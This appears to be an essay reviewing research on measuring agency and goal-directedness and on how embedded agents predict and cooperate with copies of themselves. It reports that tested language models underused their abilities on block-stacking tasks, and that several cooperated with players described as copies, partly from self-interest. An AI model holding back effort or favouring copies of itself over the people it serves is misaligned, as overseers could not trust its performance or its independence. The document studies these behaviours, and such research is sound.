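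Some researchers worry that treating agency as a natural kind makes utility maximisation look like its true form, which people, animals and AI systems have so far reached only imperfectly. The usual argument for this view is that traders can exploit anyone who isn't a utility maximiser. But someone who has no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer can avoid exploitation without a complete ranking of outcomes, by changing careers only for something strictly better.

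Critics reply that this standard for natural kinds is too strict, since many useful concepts in biology would also fail it. They add that utility maximisation belongs to the theory of rationality, and that one can reject it without giving up the concept of agency. Evolution and reinforcement learning both tend to produce systems that pursue goals, and companies have commercial reasons to build such systems.

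The sceptics also worry that attributing agency to AI could help to make the attribution true. A language model might come to pursue goals relentlessly if its training data describes AI systems as doing so. Most objects of science, such as uranium, don't change according to what people believe about them.

The critics are right about the standard, but how useful the concept is in practice depends on whether the properties that make up agency occur together. In animals they usually do. An animal that pursues food also has a clear boundary and keeps many of the same goals from day to day. A language model, by contrast, may carry out a long plan for one user and pursue something unrelated for the next, and its boundary could be drawn around the trained network, one running copy, or that copy and its tools. Researchers can infer little about whether such a system's goals will last from how well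 it plans, so they have to test for each property separately.

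## Tests that detect and measure agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper uses the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly to show that producing a result is not enough. The rock stops the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, whereas a plumber would fetch a bigger plug. Researchers can therefore test for agency by changing how the world responds to a system's actions and checking whether the system changes its policy.

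### A mouse on ice

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for utilities. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. In the diagram, an arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

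Drawing the choice as a square assumes that the mouse is an agent. To test this, the experimenter starts with unlabelled variables and gives each one a mechanism variable, which describes how the original variable depends on its inputs. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the mouse learn about the change over many trials, and checks whether the mouse's decision rule changes.

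At first, a mouse that sets off to the right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and one that sets off to the left finds it with probability 0.3. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75 percent of the time, these probabilities swap, so a mouse that wants cheese should set off to the left.

| Experiment | Response of a cheese-seeking mouse | Conclusion |
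|---|---|---|
| Make the ice more slippery | Switches to left | Its rule depends on how its choice affects its position |
| Move the cheese to the left | Switches to left | Its rule depends on where the cheese is |
| Make the cheese independent of position, then change the ice | None | It cares about position only as a way to get cheese |
| Make position independent of its choice, then move the cheese | None | It responded to the cheese only because its choice had an effect |

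The algorithm uses these results to label the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as its utility. The labels do not show whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to avoid it, because a mouse that hated cheese would respond to the same changes and produce the same diagram.

Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding are that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its inputs in any way. Another assumption is that different agents have separate utilities. If a person and a robot share one utility, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

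Few real systems allow such thorough experiments. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, commented on Zac Kenton's post about the work that its main value is conceptual and that it hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist. One of the paper's examples supports his view. In an earlier analysis, researchers had approved a recommender system that is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks, because it seemed to have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if developers fit that model to past users' behaviour, a change in how content affects people's opinions would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommender's policy. By the causal test, the system may still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

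### Thermostats and frozen policies

Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. They do count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, a policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

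This is a reasonable account of where a simple system's goals come from, but it could mislead someone who wants to know what a trained system will do. A frozen policy can still pursue a goal competently in the conditions it was trained for, and some frozen systems also adapt without retraining. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note in an essay on agency and causality that a language model can learn some things from its prompt. If a user tells a model that a tool now works in reverse and the model changes its plan, the model passes the causal test for that change, although its weights stay fixed. The essay treats adaptation as a matter of degree that depends on how fast a system adapts, how well, and to which changes. For example, a person can adapt to cold by putting on a coat much faster than a species can by growing thicker fur, which may take thousands of generations.

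### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Dennett's intentional stance suggests a measure that gives a number instead of a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, calculate how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a utility function U, in a decision process with the same set of actions A at every step,

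$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the observer's model of an agent that pursues U with competence β. The agent acts at random when β = 0 and chooses the best action more reliably as β grows. For a single decision, the probability of each action is proportional to $e^{\beta E[U \mid a]}$. $\pi_\beta$ is the most random of all the policies that achieve the same expected utility, so using it requires no assumptions about the agent beyond its goal and competence.

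Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, which makes the model go towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. With natural logarithms, the score is

$$0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 - \log 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because β can be negative. The authors accept this because either pattern is unlikely to be an accident, and they note that a minus sign could mark the second case.

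An observer who doesn't know the agent's utility function takes the highest score across a class of utility functions. This score can differ greatly from the score for a known utility function. MacDermott and colleagues tested both in a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal and wind may blow it off a cliff. They made the task easier by enlarging the goal, and scored an optimal policy at each size. When treating the utility function as unknown, they used a neural network to search for the one that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

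| Length of goal region (squares) | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a larger goal, more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The score for the unknown utility stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the real utility function does. In the first row, the unknown score should be at least as high as the known one, but it is lower because the search can miss the best function and so gives only a lower bound.

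The known-utility score is also very sensitive to mistakes. When the policy took a random action 10 percent of the time, it scored only 2.4 for the real reward but 26.1 for the best utility function the network could find. This is probably because random moves near the cliff can lose a lot of reward, so an agent pursuing the real reward would hardly ever make them. A low score for the intended goal therefore doesn't mean the behaviour is aimless.

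### How rarely chance does as well

Kosoy's measure compares a policy's results, instead of its individual actions, with chance. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define the intelligence of an agent by how unlikely it is that a policy drawn from some baseline distribution ξ would do at least as well. If V(π) is the lower expectation of utility under policy π, the score of an agent with policy π\* is

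$$g(\pi^*) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[V(\pi) \ge V(\pi^*)\big]$$

In a maze with ten forks, a mouse's utility could be the number of correct turns it makes. A baseline that picks each turn by tossing a coin gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, so a mouse that does the same scores 10 bits. A mouse with nine correct turns scores about 6.5 bits, because 11 of the 1,024 possible routes have at least nine correct turns.

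This definition takes the utility function as given. An observer who has to infer the goal must penalise complicated utility functions, because every mouse perfectly achieves the goal "make exactly the turns that this mouse makes". The natural penalty is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the utility function. A list of ten arbitrary turns takes about ten bits to specify, which cancels the ten bits that the mouse scores for following it. In a maze with 1,000 forks, a mouse that always turns towards the cheese would score 1,000 bits before the penalty. Specifying "reach the cheese" takes far fewer bits, so most of the score remains.

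The score also depends on the baseline. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to policies that a short program can produce. A rock's policy of doing nothing is then so probable that the rock can't score more than a few bits on any utility function, even one that rewards lying still. However, any agent whose successful policy is very simple also gets a low score.

Scoring an agent that is part of the world requires locating it first. AIXI's hypotheses need "bridge rules" that connect the laws of physics to the agent's own camera and motors, which gives the agent's viewpoint a special status. Because "all pixels are black" is a simple event for AIXI, it gives significant weight to the hypothesis that physics will change when its camera is covered. Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes this special viewpoint by treating the agent as a program that the universe may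 or may not be running.

A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the world runs, based on whether the physical state depends on their output. Suppose a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1 and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. The probability that the world is running the program is then at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the lamp behaved the same way for both outputs, the lower bound would be zero. The uncertainty is essential because, with a single probability distribution, the transform would imply, more or less, that every program is always running.

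Together, the two definitions suggest a way to search for agents, by looking for programs that the world very probably runs and that score highly on some simple utility function. But such a search could never show that an agent is absent, because the bridge transform gives only a lower bound, and a more detailed look at the world might always reveal more computations.

This one-sidedness also limits which goals an agent can have. A maximin agent already allows for the possibility that a bad computation is running, so making certain that it runs can't lower the agent's guaranteed utility. More computation is therefore never worse. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst possible outcome and an extra copy of itself can never be bad. People can imagine lives worse than death, and when a reader asked how the theory could model humans, Kosoy answered, "The short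 answer is, I don't know." She regards this as the strongest objection to the theory. The problem is serious because one possible use of the theory is to help an AI system identify what people want.

### What a competent agent must know

The tests so far start from a model of the environment and look for a goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead start from known goals and recover a model of the environment. They prove that if an agent is good enough at enough goals, anyone who can give it goals and watch what it does can work out how its environment behaves.

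The goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and alternatives between such sequences. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see and can reach from one another, and its probabilities never change. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the observer can recover an estimate $\hat P$ with

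$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent chooses between goals that exclude each other. For instance, an observer could ask the mouse on the ice to make a move succeed either more than k times in 100 attempts or at most k times, and to show its choice by its first action. If a competent mouse switches from the first goal to the second as k rises past about 75, the observer can infer that the move succeeds about 75 percent of the time. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error in this estimate is at most 0.065 for goals with 101 steps and 0.0065 for goals with 10,001.

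The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For a transition with probability 0.001, the error bound at 101 steps is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard of competence and still be badly wrong about the probability of a rare disaster. If an agent optimizes only for the next step, its policy may contain no information about the transition probabilities, even when that policy is optimal.

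Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem is stronger than the good regulator theorem, in which the observer supplies the model, so even a doorstop counts as having one. Here the policy itself contains the information, which matches the real environment. But the theorem does not show that the agent uses this information to plan, since a huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy its conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends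 the result to partially observable environments, which removes one of its less realistic assumptions.

As argued earlier, an agent can't hold a full model of a world larger than itself. If competence at every long goal requires an accurate model, as this result implies, then no such agent can be competent at every long goal in the real world. Infra-Bayesian agents aim only for the reward that a partial law can guarantee.

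### Do language models use their abilities?

MEG treats a clumsy agent and a half-hearted one alike, since both choose good actions only some of the time. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual reward} - \text{random reward}}{\text{reward with full use of abilities} - \text{random reward}}$$

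They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. The researchers also tested separately how well the model could estimate one block's height, then simulated how high a tower it would build if it measured that well every time. If random choice gives 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities gives 17.4 cm, and its actual towers average 16.8 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.75.

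In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build those towers despite distractions and random slips, or do all of this without knowing the heights. Each model attempted every task 30 times for each number of blocks. No model was clearly using its full abilities on the tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and noted that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still did not use its full abilities.

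The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those aims rather than lacking motivation. The score would miss a model that also held back on the separate subtasks, because its abilities would be underestimated. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

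### What the tester has to choose

All these tests depend on which variables the tester includes. If Kenton and colleagues' mouse experiment left out the cheese, the algorithm would label the mouse's position as the mouse's goal. MacDermott and colleagues add that the causal definition does not determine which variables count as mechanisms, and that the algorithm finds no agent if the same mouse is described without mechanism variables. The choice of variables also matters for MEG, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore be pointless.

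Access to experiments matters just as much. MEG scores behaviour only in the situations the system encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them into different parts of the environment. Causal experiments can reveal which goals persist when conditions change, but the experimenter must be able to change the conditions and give the system information about the change. This is feasible in a simulator but much harder for a recommender system with millions of users, where the relevant mechanism is how people form opinions.

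The tester also has to decide which goals to consider, and might not think of the real one. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues helps a little by showing that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, its MEG for that state is at least as high as its MEG for the outcome. If a system is working towards something next year, the tester can therefore detect this from its effects on the world tomorrow, as long as they measure enough of the world's state tomorrow.

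*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues from problems like these that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong, since a score can depend on the tester's choices without being arbitrary. A high score is evidence that a system's behaviour is directed at the goal in question, but a low score may only mean that the tester looked for the wrong goal.

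## Agents that predict themselves and one another

When two agents reason about each other, the best choice for each depends on a prediction of the other, which is also predicting it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a scene from William Goldman's *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned. He considers what Westley would expect him to think, then what Westley would expect him to conclude from that, and he could continue this way indefinitely. Psychologists call reasoning about other people's beliefs theory of mind, and it becomes recursive when those beliefs are about one's own beliefs. If two programs predict each other by simulation, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever finishes.

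Game theorists usually avoid this regress by assuming a Nash equilibrium, but that leaves open why players would arrive at one. In rock, paper, scissors, a player whose opponent usually chooses rock has good reason to choose paper instead of the even mixture that the equilibrium prescribes. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave an answer based on learning. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and always plays a best reply to these beliefs. In a repeated game where everyone sees everyone's actions, such players eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, provided that each prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies. If Alice gives Bob's actual strategy a prior weight of w, then her total prediction error over the infinite game, in the usual logarithmic measure,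 is at most log(1/w).

### Why the best reply is often off the list

Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly play matching pennies. Each shows one side of a coin, and Alice wins if the sides match and Bob wins otherwise. Each assumes that the other is using some program that decides within one second. To find her best reply, Alice has to work out what all those programs would do, which takes her much longer than a second. Bob has the same problem, so each ends up using a strategy that the other assumed was impossible. Kosoy and Pathak state the general problem that a strategy with low regret against every strategy in a class may itself lie outside the class.

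*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing strategy to the list doesn't help. If Bob adds Alice's strategy, his beliefs change, and so does his best reply, which may not be on Alice's list. If she then adds that reply, her own best reply changes. They need a class of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that class, and finding a large one is the grain-of-truth problem.

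It is easy to find a small class of strategies that contains a best reply to any belief about which of its strategies the opponent is using. In an example from Kalai and Lehrer, two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each expects the other to use a "grim trigger" strategy. This strategy cooperates until some round t or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. After the first defection, both players expect only defection, and the best reply to that is to defect. Each player therefore only has to choose when to defect first, and every choice gives another grim trigger strategy, so the best reply is always in the class. However, the players assign no probability to an opponent who would cooperate again after a defection.

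### An oracle for questions about itself

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a solution called a reflective oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. Programs can query a reflective oracle about other programs that use the same oracle. Each query has the form "Does program T, given input x, output heads with probability greater than p?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

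The oracle avoids contradicting itself because it may randomise when the probability in question exactly equals the threshold. Suppose program T queries the oracle on whether T itself will output heads with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Any fixed answer would be false. Now let the oracle answer yes with probability r, so that T outputs heads with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and T would never output heads. If 1 − r were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, and T would always output heads. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be 1/2. T then outputs heads with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to randomise.

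Players can use the same device to choose actions. Suppose actions A and B have expected rewards $V_A$ and $V_B$ between 0 and 1. The player writes a program that outputs A with probability

$$\tfrac12\,(1 + V_A - V_B)$$

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. The answer is yes if A is better and no if B is better, and if they are equally good, the oracle may choose at random. The best reply is therefore itself a program that uses the oracle, so it belongs to the class of strategies that the players consider. In matching pennies, this is how two players who have no reason of their own to randomise can end up showing each side half the time.

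*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already proved that a Bayesian agent with such an oracle has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. Wyeth and colleagues used the same idea to solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, with a class that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to every reasonable prior over the class. Their results also cover players who do not know what game they are in, or even that other players exist. Purely Bayesian players may explore too little in that case. If the players instead use Thompson sampling, which explores more, then in any computable game the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best reply tends to 1.

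Earlier theorems seemed to rule this out. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved one of them for games such as matching pennies, with a small random amount added to every payoff. The two actions then almost never have exactly equal value, so a rational player never randomises. Either the opponent fails to learn to predict that player, or it learns and can exploit them. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable, so it excludes almost all such payoffs, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. The answer is sound, but the result depends heavily on the oracle's fine adjustments.

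The oracle is at best limit-computable, so a program can only approximate it, as with AIXI. More awkwardly, all players must use the same oracle. Oracles can differ in how they treat ties and endless computations, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see why separate people would share one, though they suggest that members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind might. Kosoy and Pathak still consider finding a general and natural class an open problem, and their robust bandits avoid it by requiring only a partial law of the opponent's behaviour.

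### Beliefs about universes

The players in these theorems treat their own choices as separate from the world they are learning about. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* do not. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe" λ, which gives probabilities for the agent's own next action as well as for its next observation and reward. The agent gives each universe a prior weight w(λ), and its overall prediction ρ is the weighted average. After taking action a, it updates the weights by

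$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

where h is the history so far. It then updates again on what it observes. An ordinary Bayesian agent takes only the second step. For an embedded agent, its own action is evidence about which universe it lives in. If it finds itself cooperating, it gives more weight to universes in which agents like it cooperate, and some of those agents may be its opponents. When it chooses, it compares actions by the rewards it would expect after updating on each of them, as evidential decision theory recommends.

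Self-prediction can also replace much of an agent's planning. The agent can choose the best next action by assuming it will then act as it predicts, instead of searching through everything it might do. As it learns that it always improves its choices this way, its predictions come to include those improvements, and planning one step ahead becomes planning two steps ahead, then more. The proof that this leads to full long-range planning also requires, roughly, that an unexpected action doesn't leave the agent much worse at planning. That condition fails for agents with a Solomonoff prior, but an agent that deliberately plans further ahead as time passes doesn't need it.

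All this assumes a grain of truth, which is now a stronger assumption because the true universe includes the agent. The paper satisfies it in two ways, with reflective oracles and with a new construction called the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that the programs in its own hypotheses can query. If the assumption holds, the agents' predictions of themselves and one another converge to the truth. The agents then have what the paper calls infinite-order theory of mind, without reasoning through "I think that you think" one level at a time.

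### Functional similarity and the twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Two agents are functionally similar when knowing how one of them behaves tells you something about how the other behaves. They may be copies of one AI model, or share genes, or have found the same solution to the same problem independently. For a policy π and an environment ν that contains the other agent, the degree of functional similarity is

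$$S = \log \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

which compares the probability of finding the two together with what it would be if they were unrelated. The average of S is the mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment. Suppose two players are each equally likely to cooperate or defect, and act alike with probability 0.8. They then both cooperate with probability 0.4, compared with 0.25 for unrelated players, so S is 0.68 bits for that pair of policies. Over all four pairs, it averages 0.28 bits. If S is zero for every pair, an embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one.

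The Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, in which evidential reasoners cooperate and causal ones defect, is called the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. If the other player acts alike only with probability p, the expected rewards with the payoffs used earlier are

$$E[\text{cooperate}] = 3p, \qquad E[\text{defect}] = p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$$

Cooperation has the higher expected reward when p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At p = 0.8, the expected reward is 2.4 for cooperation and 1.8 for defection, while at p = 0.6 it is 1.8 for cooperation and 2.6 for defection.

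Suppose two copies each assign a probability of only 0.1 to being copies, and otherwise expect the other player's choices to be unrelated to their own, like the tosses of a fair coin. Both care only about the current round. The probability p that their actions match is at first 0.55. Each round in which they do match doubles the odds that the players are copies, so p rises to 0.59, 0.65 and then 0.74. It is too low for cooperation in the first three rounds, so both defect, but they cooperate from the fourth round on.

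With a more realistic prior, the two copies might never come to cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* analyses a case in which a stranger might always defect. A long run of mutual defection is then much less surprising between strangers, so it is weaker evidence of facing a copy. If the probability that a stranger always defects is 0.25, the copies eventually cooperate only if each started with a probability above 1/9 of facing a copy.

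### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers switching actions assumes that everyone else will carry on as before. The paper replaces that assumption with the player's beliefs about what a switch would indicate. A set of policies and beliefs is a subjective embedded equilibrium if two conditions hold:

- Each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how the others act when it acts in a certain way.
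- The course of events that each agent expects is the one that really occurs.

Mutual cooperation in the twin dilemma is a subjective equilibrium if each player believes "I cooperate if and only if the other does". Both cooperate, so nothing contradicts the belief. In an embedded equilibrium, the players also agree on what would follow if one of them switched actions. They base this on a common probability distribution over possible universes, for example those in which all players run the same program. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective equilibria match no embedded equilibrium.

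The main convergence theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which the players see all actions and know their own rewards. The players must choose best responses, and their beliefs must contain a grain of truth and give every possible history positive probability. For any ε > 0, there is then a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the players are in a subjective embedded equilibrium, except that their predictions may be off by up to ε. If they also have the same beliefs about the universe, play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

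Outside repeated games, subjective embedded equilibrium rules out very little. When agents also have to learn what their rewards depend on, any deterministic policies form such an equilibrium for some choice of beliefs, because agents can hold beliefs they never test, such as the dogmatic prior. The same is true of the subjective version of Nash equilibrium, so this is a general weakness of learning from one's own behaviour. Convergence alone is therefore little evidence that agents will do well.

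### Why a simple universe contains similar agents

The amount of cooperation in these examples depends on the prior probability of a copy. The paper bases this prior on Occam's razor. A universal prior favours shorter programs, and a program for two identical agents needs to describe the agent only once and specify that it is used twice. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing two copies takes only slightly more than 1,000. The paper proves that under a Solomonoff prior, the average functional similarity between an agent and its environment is always positive.

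The paper argues from this saving in length that a copy has a high prior probability, which seems hasty. A copy has far more weight than any particular stranger of the same complexity, but there are about 2^1,000 possible strangers with 1,000-bit descriptions, and their weights add up. The copy's prior probability therefore depends mainly on the length of the instruction "use this twice". If that instruction takes ten bits, the prior is very roughly one in a thousand, however complicated the agent is. That is still high enough to matter, because ten matching choices, each of which a stranger would match half the time, would raise the odds about a thousandfold. So Occam's razor gives agents good reason to take the possibility of a copy seriously, but weaker reason to expect one.

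### Superrationality and similarity scores

Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that perfectly rational players who know one another to be rational will reach the same conclusion, so each should choose the action that is best if everyone chooses it. He called this superrationality. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it means cooperating. Superrationality requires the players to be completely similar, whereas functional similarity comes in degrees and has to be learned.

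The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibria allow players' actions to depend on one another to varying degrees. Such an equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions. Each action a player might take is at least as good for that player as any alternative, given what each action indicates about the other players' actions. Spohn asks which patterns of dependence are stable, and embedded equilibria build on his idea by adding learners who can arrive at those stable patterns.

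Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues took a more practical approach, in which players see a single number that measures how different they are. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) develops an equilibrium concept for similarity scores. All players use the same strategy, and a player who considers changing it expects each other player to make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep the current strategy. The strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no change is profitable under that assumption. At b = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 it is the strategy that is best when everyone uses it.

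If both players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, one of them could switch to defecting with a small probability q. This would raise that player's expected payoff by 2q, because defecting against a cooperator yields 5 instead of 3. But the other player would then defect with probability bq, which would lower the first player's expected payoff by 3bq. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable if b is at least 2/3. Kundu and colleagues also prove that in an equilibrium among n equally similar players, no player's payoff is more than $R(1 - b^{n-1})$ below that of the best shared strategy, where R is the range of payoffs. With R = 5 and b = 0.95, this limit is 0.25 for two players but 1.85 for ten, so a high score guarantees much less in a large group.

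### Is one's own choice evidence?

Causal decision theorists object that none of this gives a player a reason to cooperate, since its choice still has no effect on the copy. On this view, a player who cooperates because doing so is evidence that the copy will cooperate too is confusing a sign of a good result with a way to cause it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends the evidential rule on the grounds that it makes new forms of cooperation possible and that it suits today's AI models, which learn conditional probabilities and cannot easily represent causal interventions. The first reason won't persuade a causal theorist, who already agrees that two cooperators do better than two defectors. The second concerns what is convenient to build. A stronger reply to the causal theorist is the designer's argument from Newcomb's problem, that a developer who releases many copies of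 a program has a causal reason to make them cooperate with one another. This argument works well for exact copies but is weak for programs from different developers, which are only similar.

The disagreement is over what a player should believe the other would do if it defected itself. Within any single universe, the players act independently once the history is fixed, so one player's choice is evidence about the other's only because the player is unsure which universe it is in. Once a player is certain that both will cooperate, it gives its own defection a probability of zero, and its beliefs no longer determine what the other would do in that case. The paper fills this gap by taking the limit of beliefs in which mutual defection has a small and shrinking probability. A limit in which the players defect by mistake, independently of each other, would fit the same course of play but make defection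 the best response. Since neither player ever defects, no observation can decide between the two limits.

In practice, agents may overestimate how alike they are. An agent that believes p is 0.9 when it is 0.6 will cooperate and lose 0.8 a round by the calculation above. A rival could also imitate the agent for a while to exploit it later. Learning gives some protection in a repeated game, where one mismatched action rules out an exact deterministic copy, but none in a single round. Kundu and colleagues found that language models asked to compare themselves with another model, by reading its reasoning, systematically judged the two to be highly similar. The Gemini and Claude models they tested also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise. Developers therefore have good reason not to let agents measure similarity themselves, although models in the same study cooperated more consistently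 when they did.

### Do language models cooperate with copies?

Kundu and colleagues asked nine language models to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, ten times at each similarity score from 0 to 100 percent. With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at a score of 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of games at a score of 80 percent, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

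The models' written reasoning suggests that the cooperation was mostly self-interested. Arguments of Hofstadter's kind became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96 percent of answers, while concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker even at a score of 100 percent. Several other models read the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They usually assumed that it would otherwise defect, in which case, with the payoffs above, cooperation has the higher expected payoff once the score exceeds 1/3. Occasionally they assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite of what they did, which raises the threshold to 5/7.

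These models received a number and did not play against real copies. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) instead told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself. In each of 20 rounds, a player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With two players, a contributor gets back only 0.8 of each point, so a selfish player keeps everything. The claim that a model was playing itself was false in the first two experiments, where GPT-4o actually played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The table gives the change in average contribution per round when a model was told it was playing itself, for games in which both players were instructed to pursue the collective good or their own gain.

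| Model | Collective, experiment 1 | Selfish, experiment 1 | Collective, experiment 2 | Selfish, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

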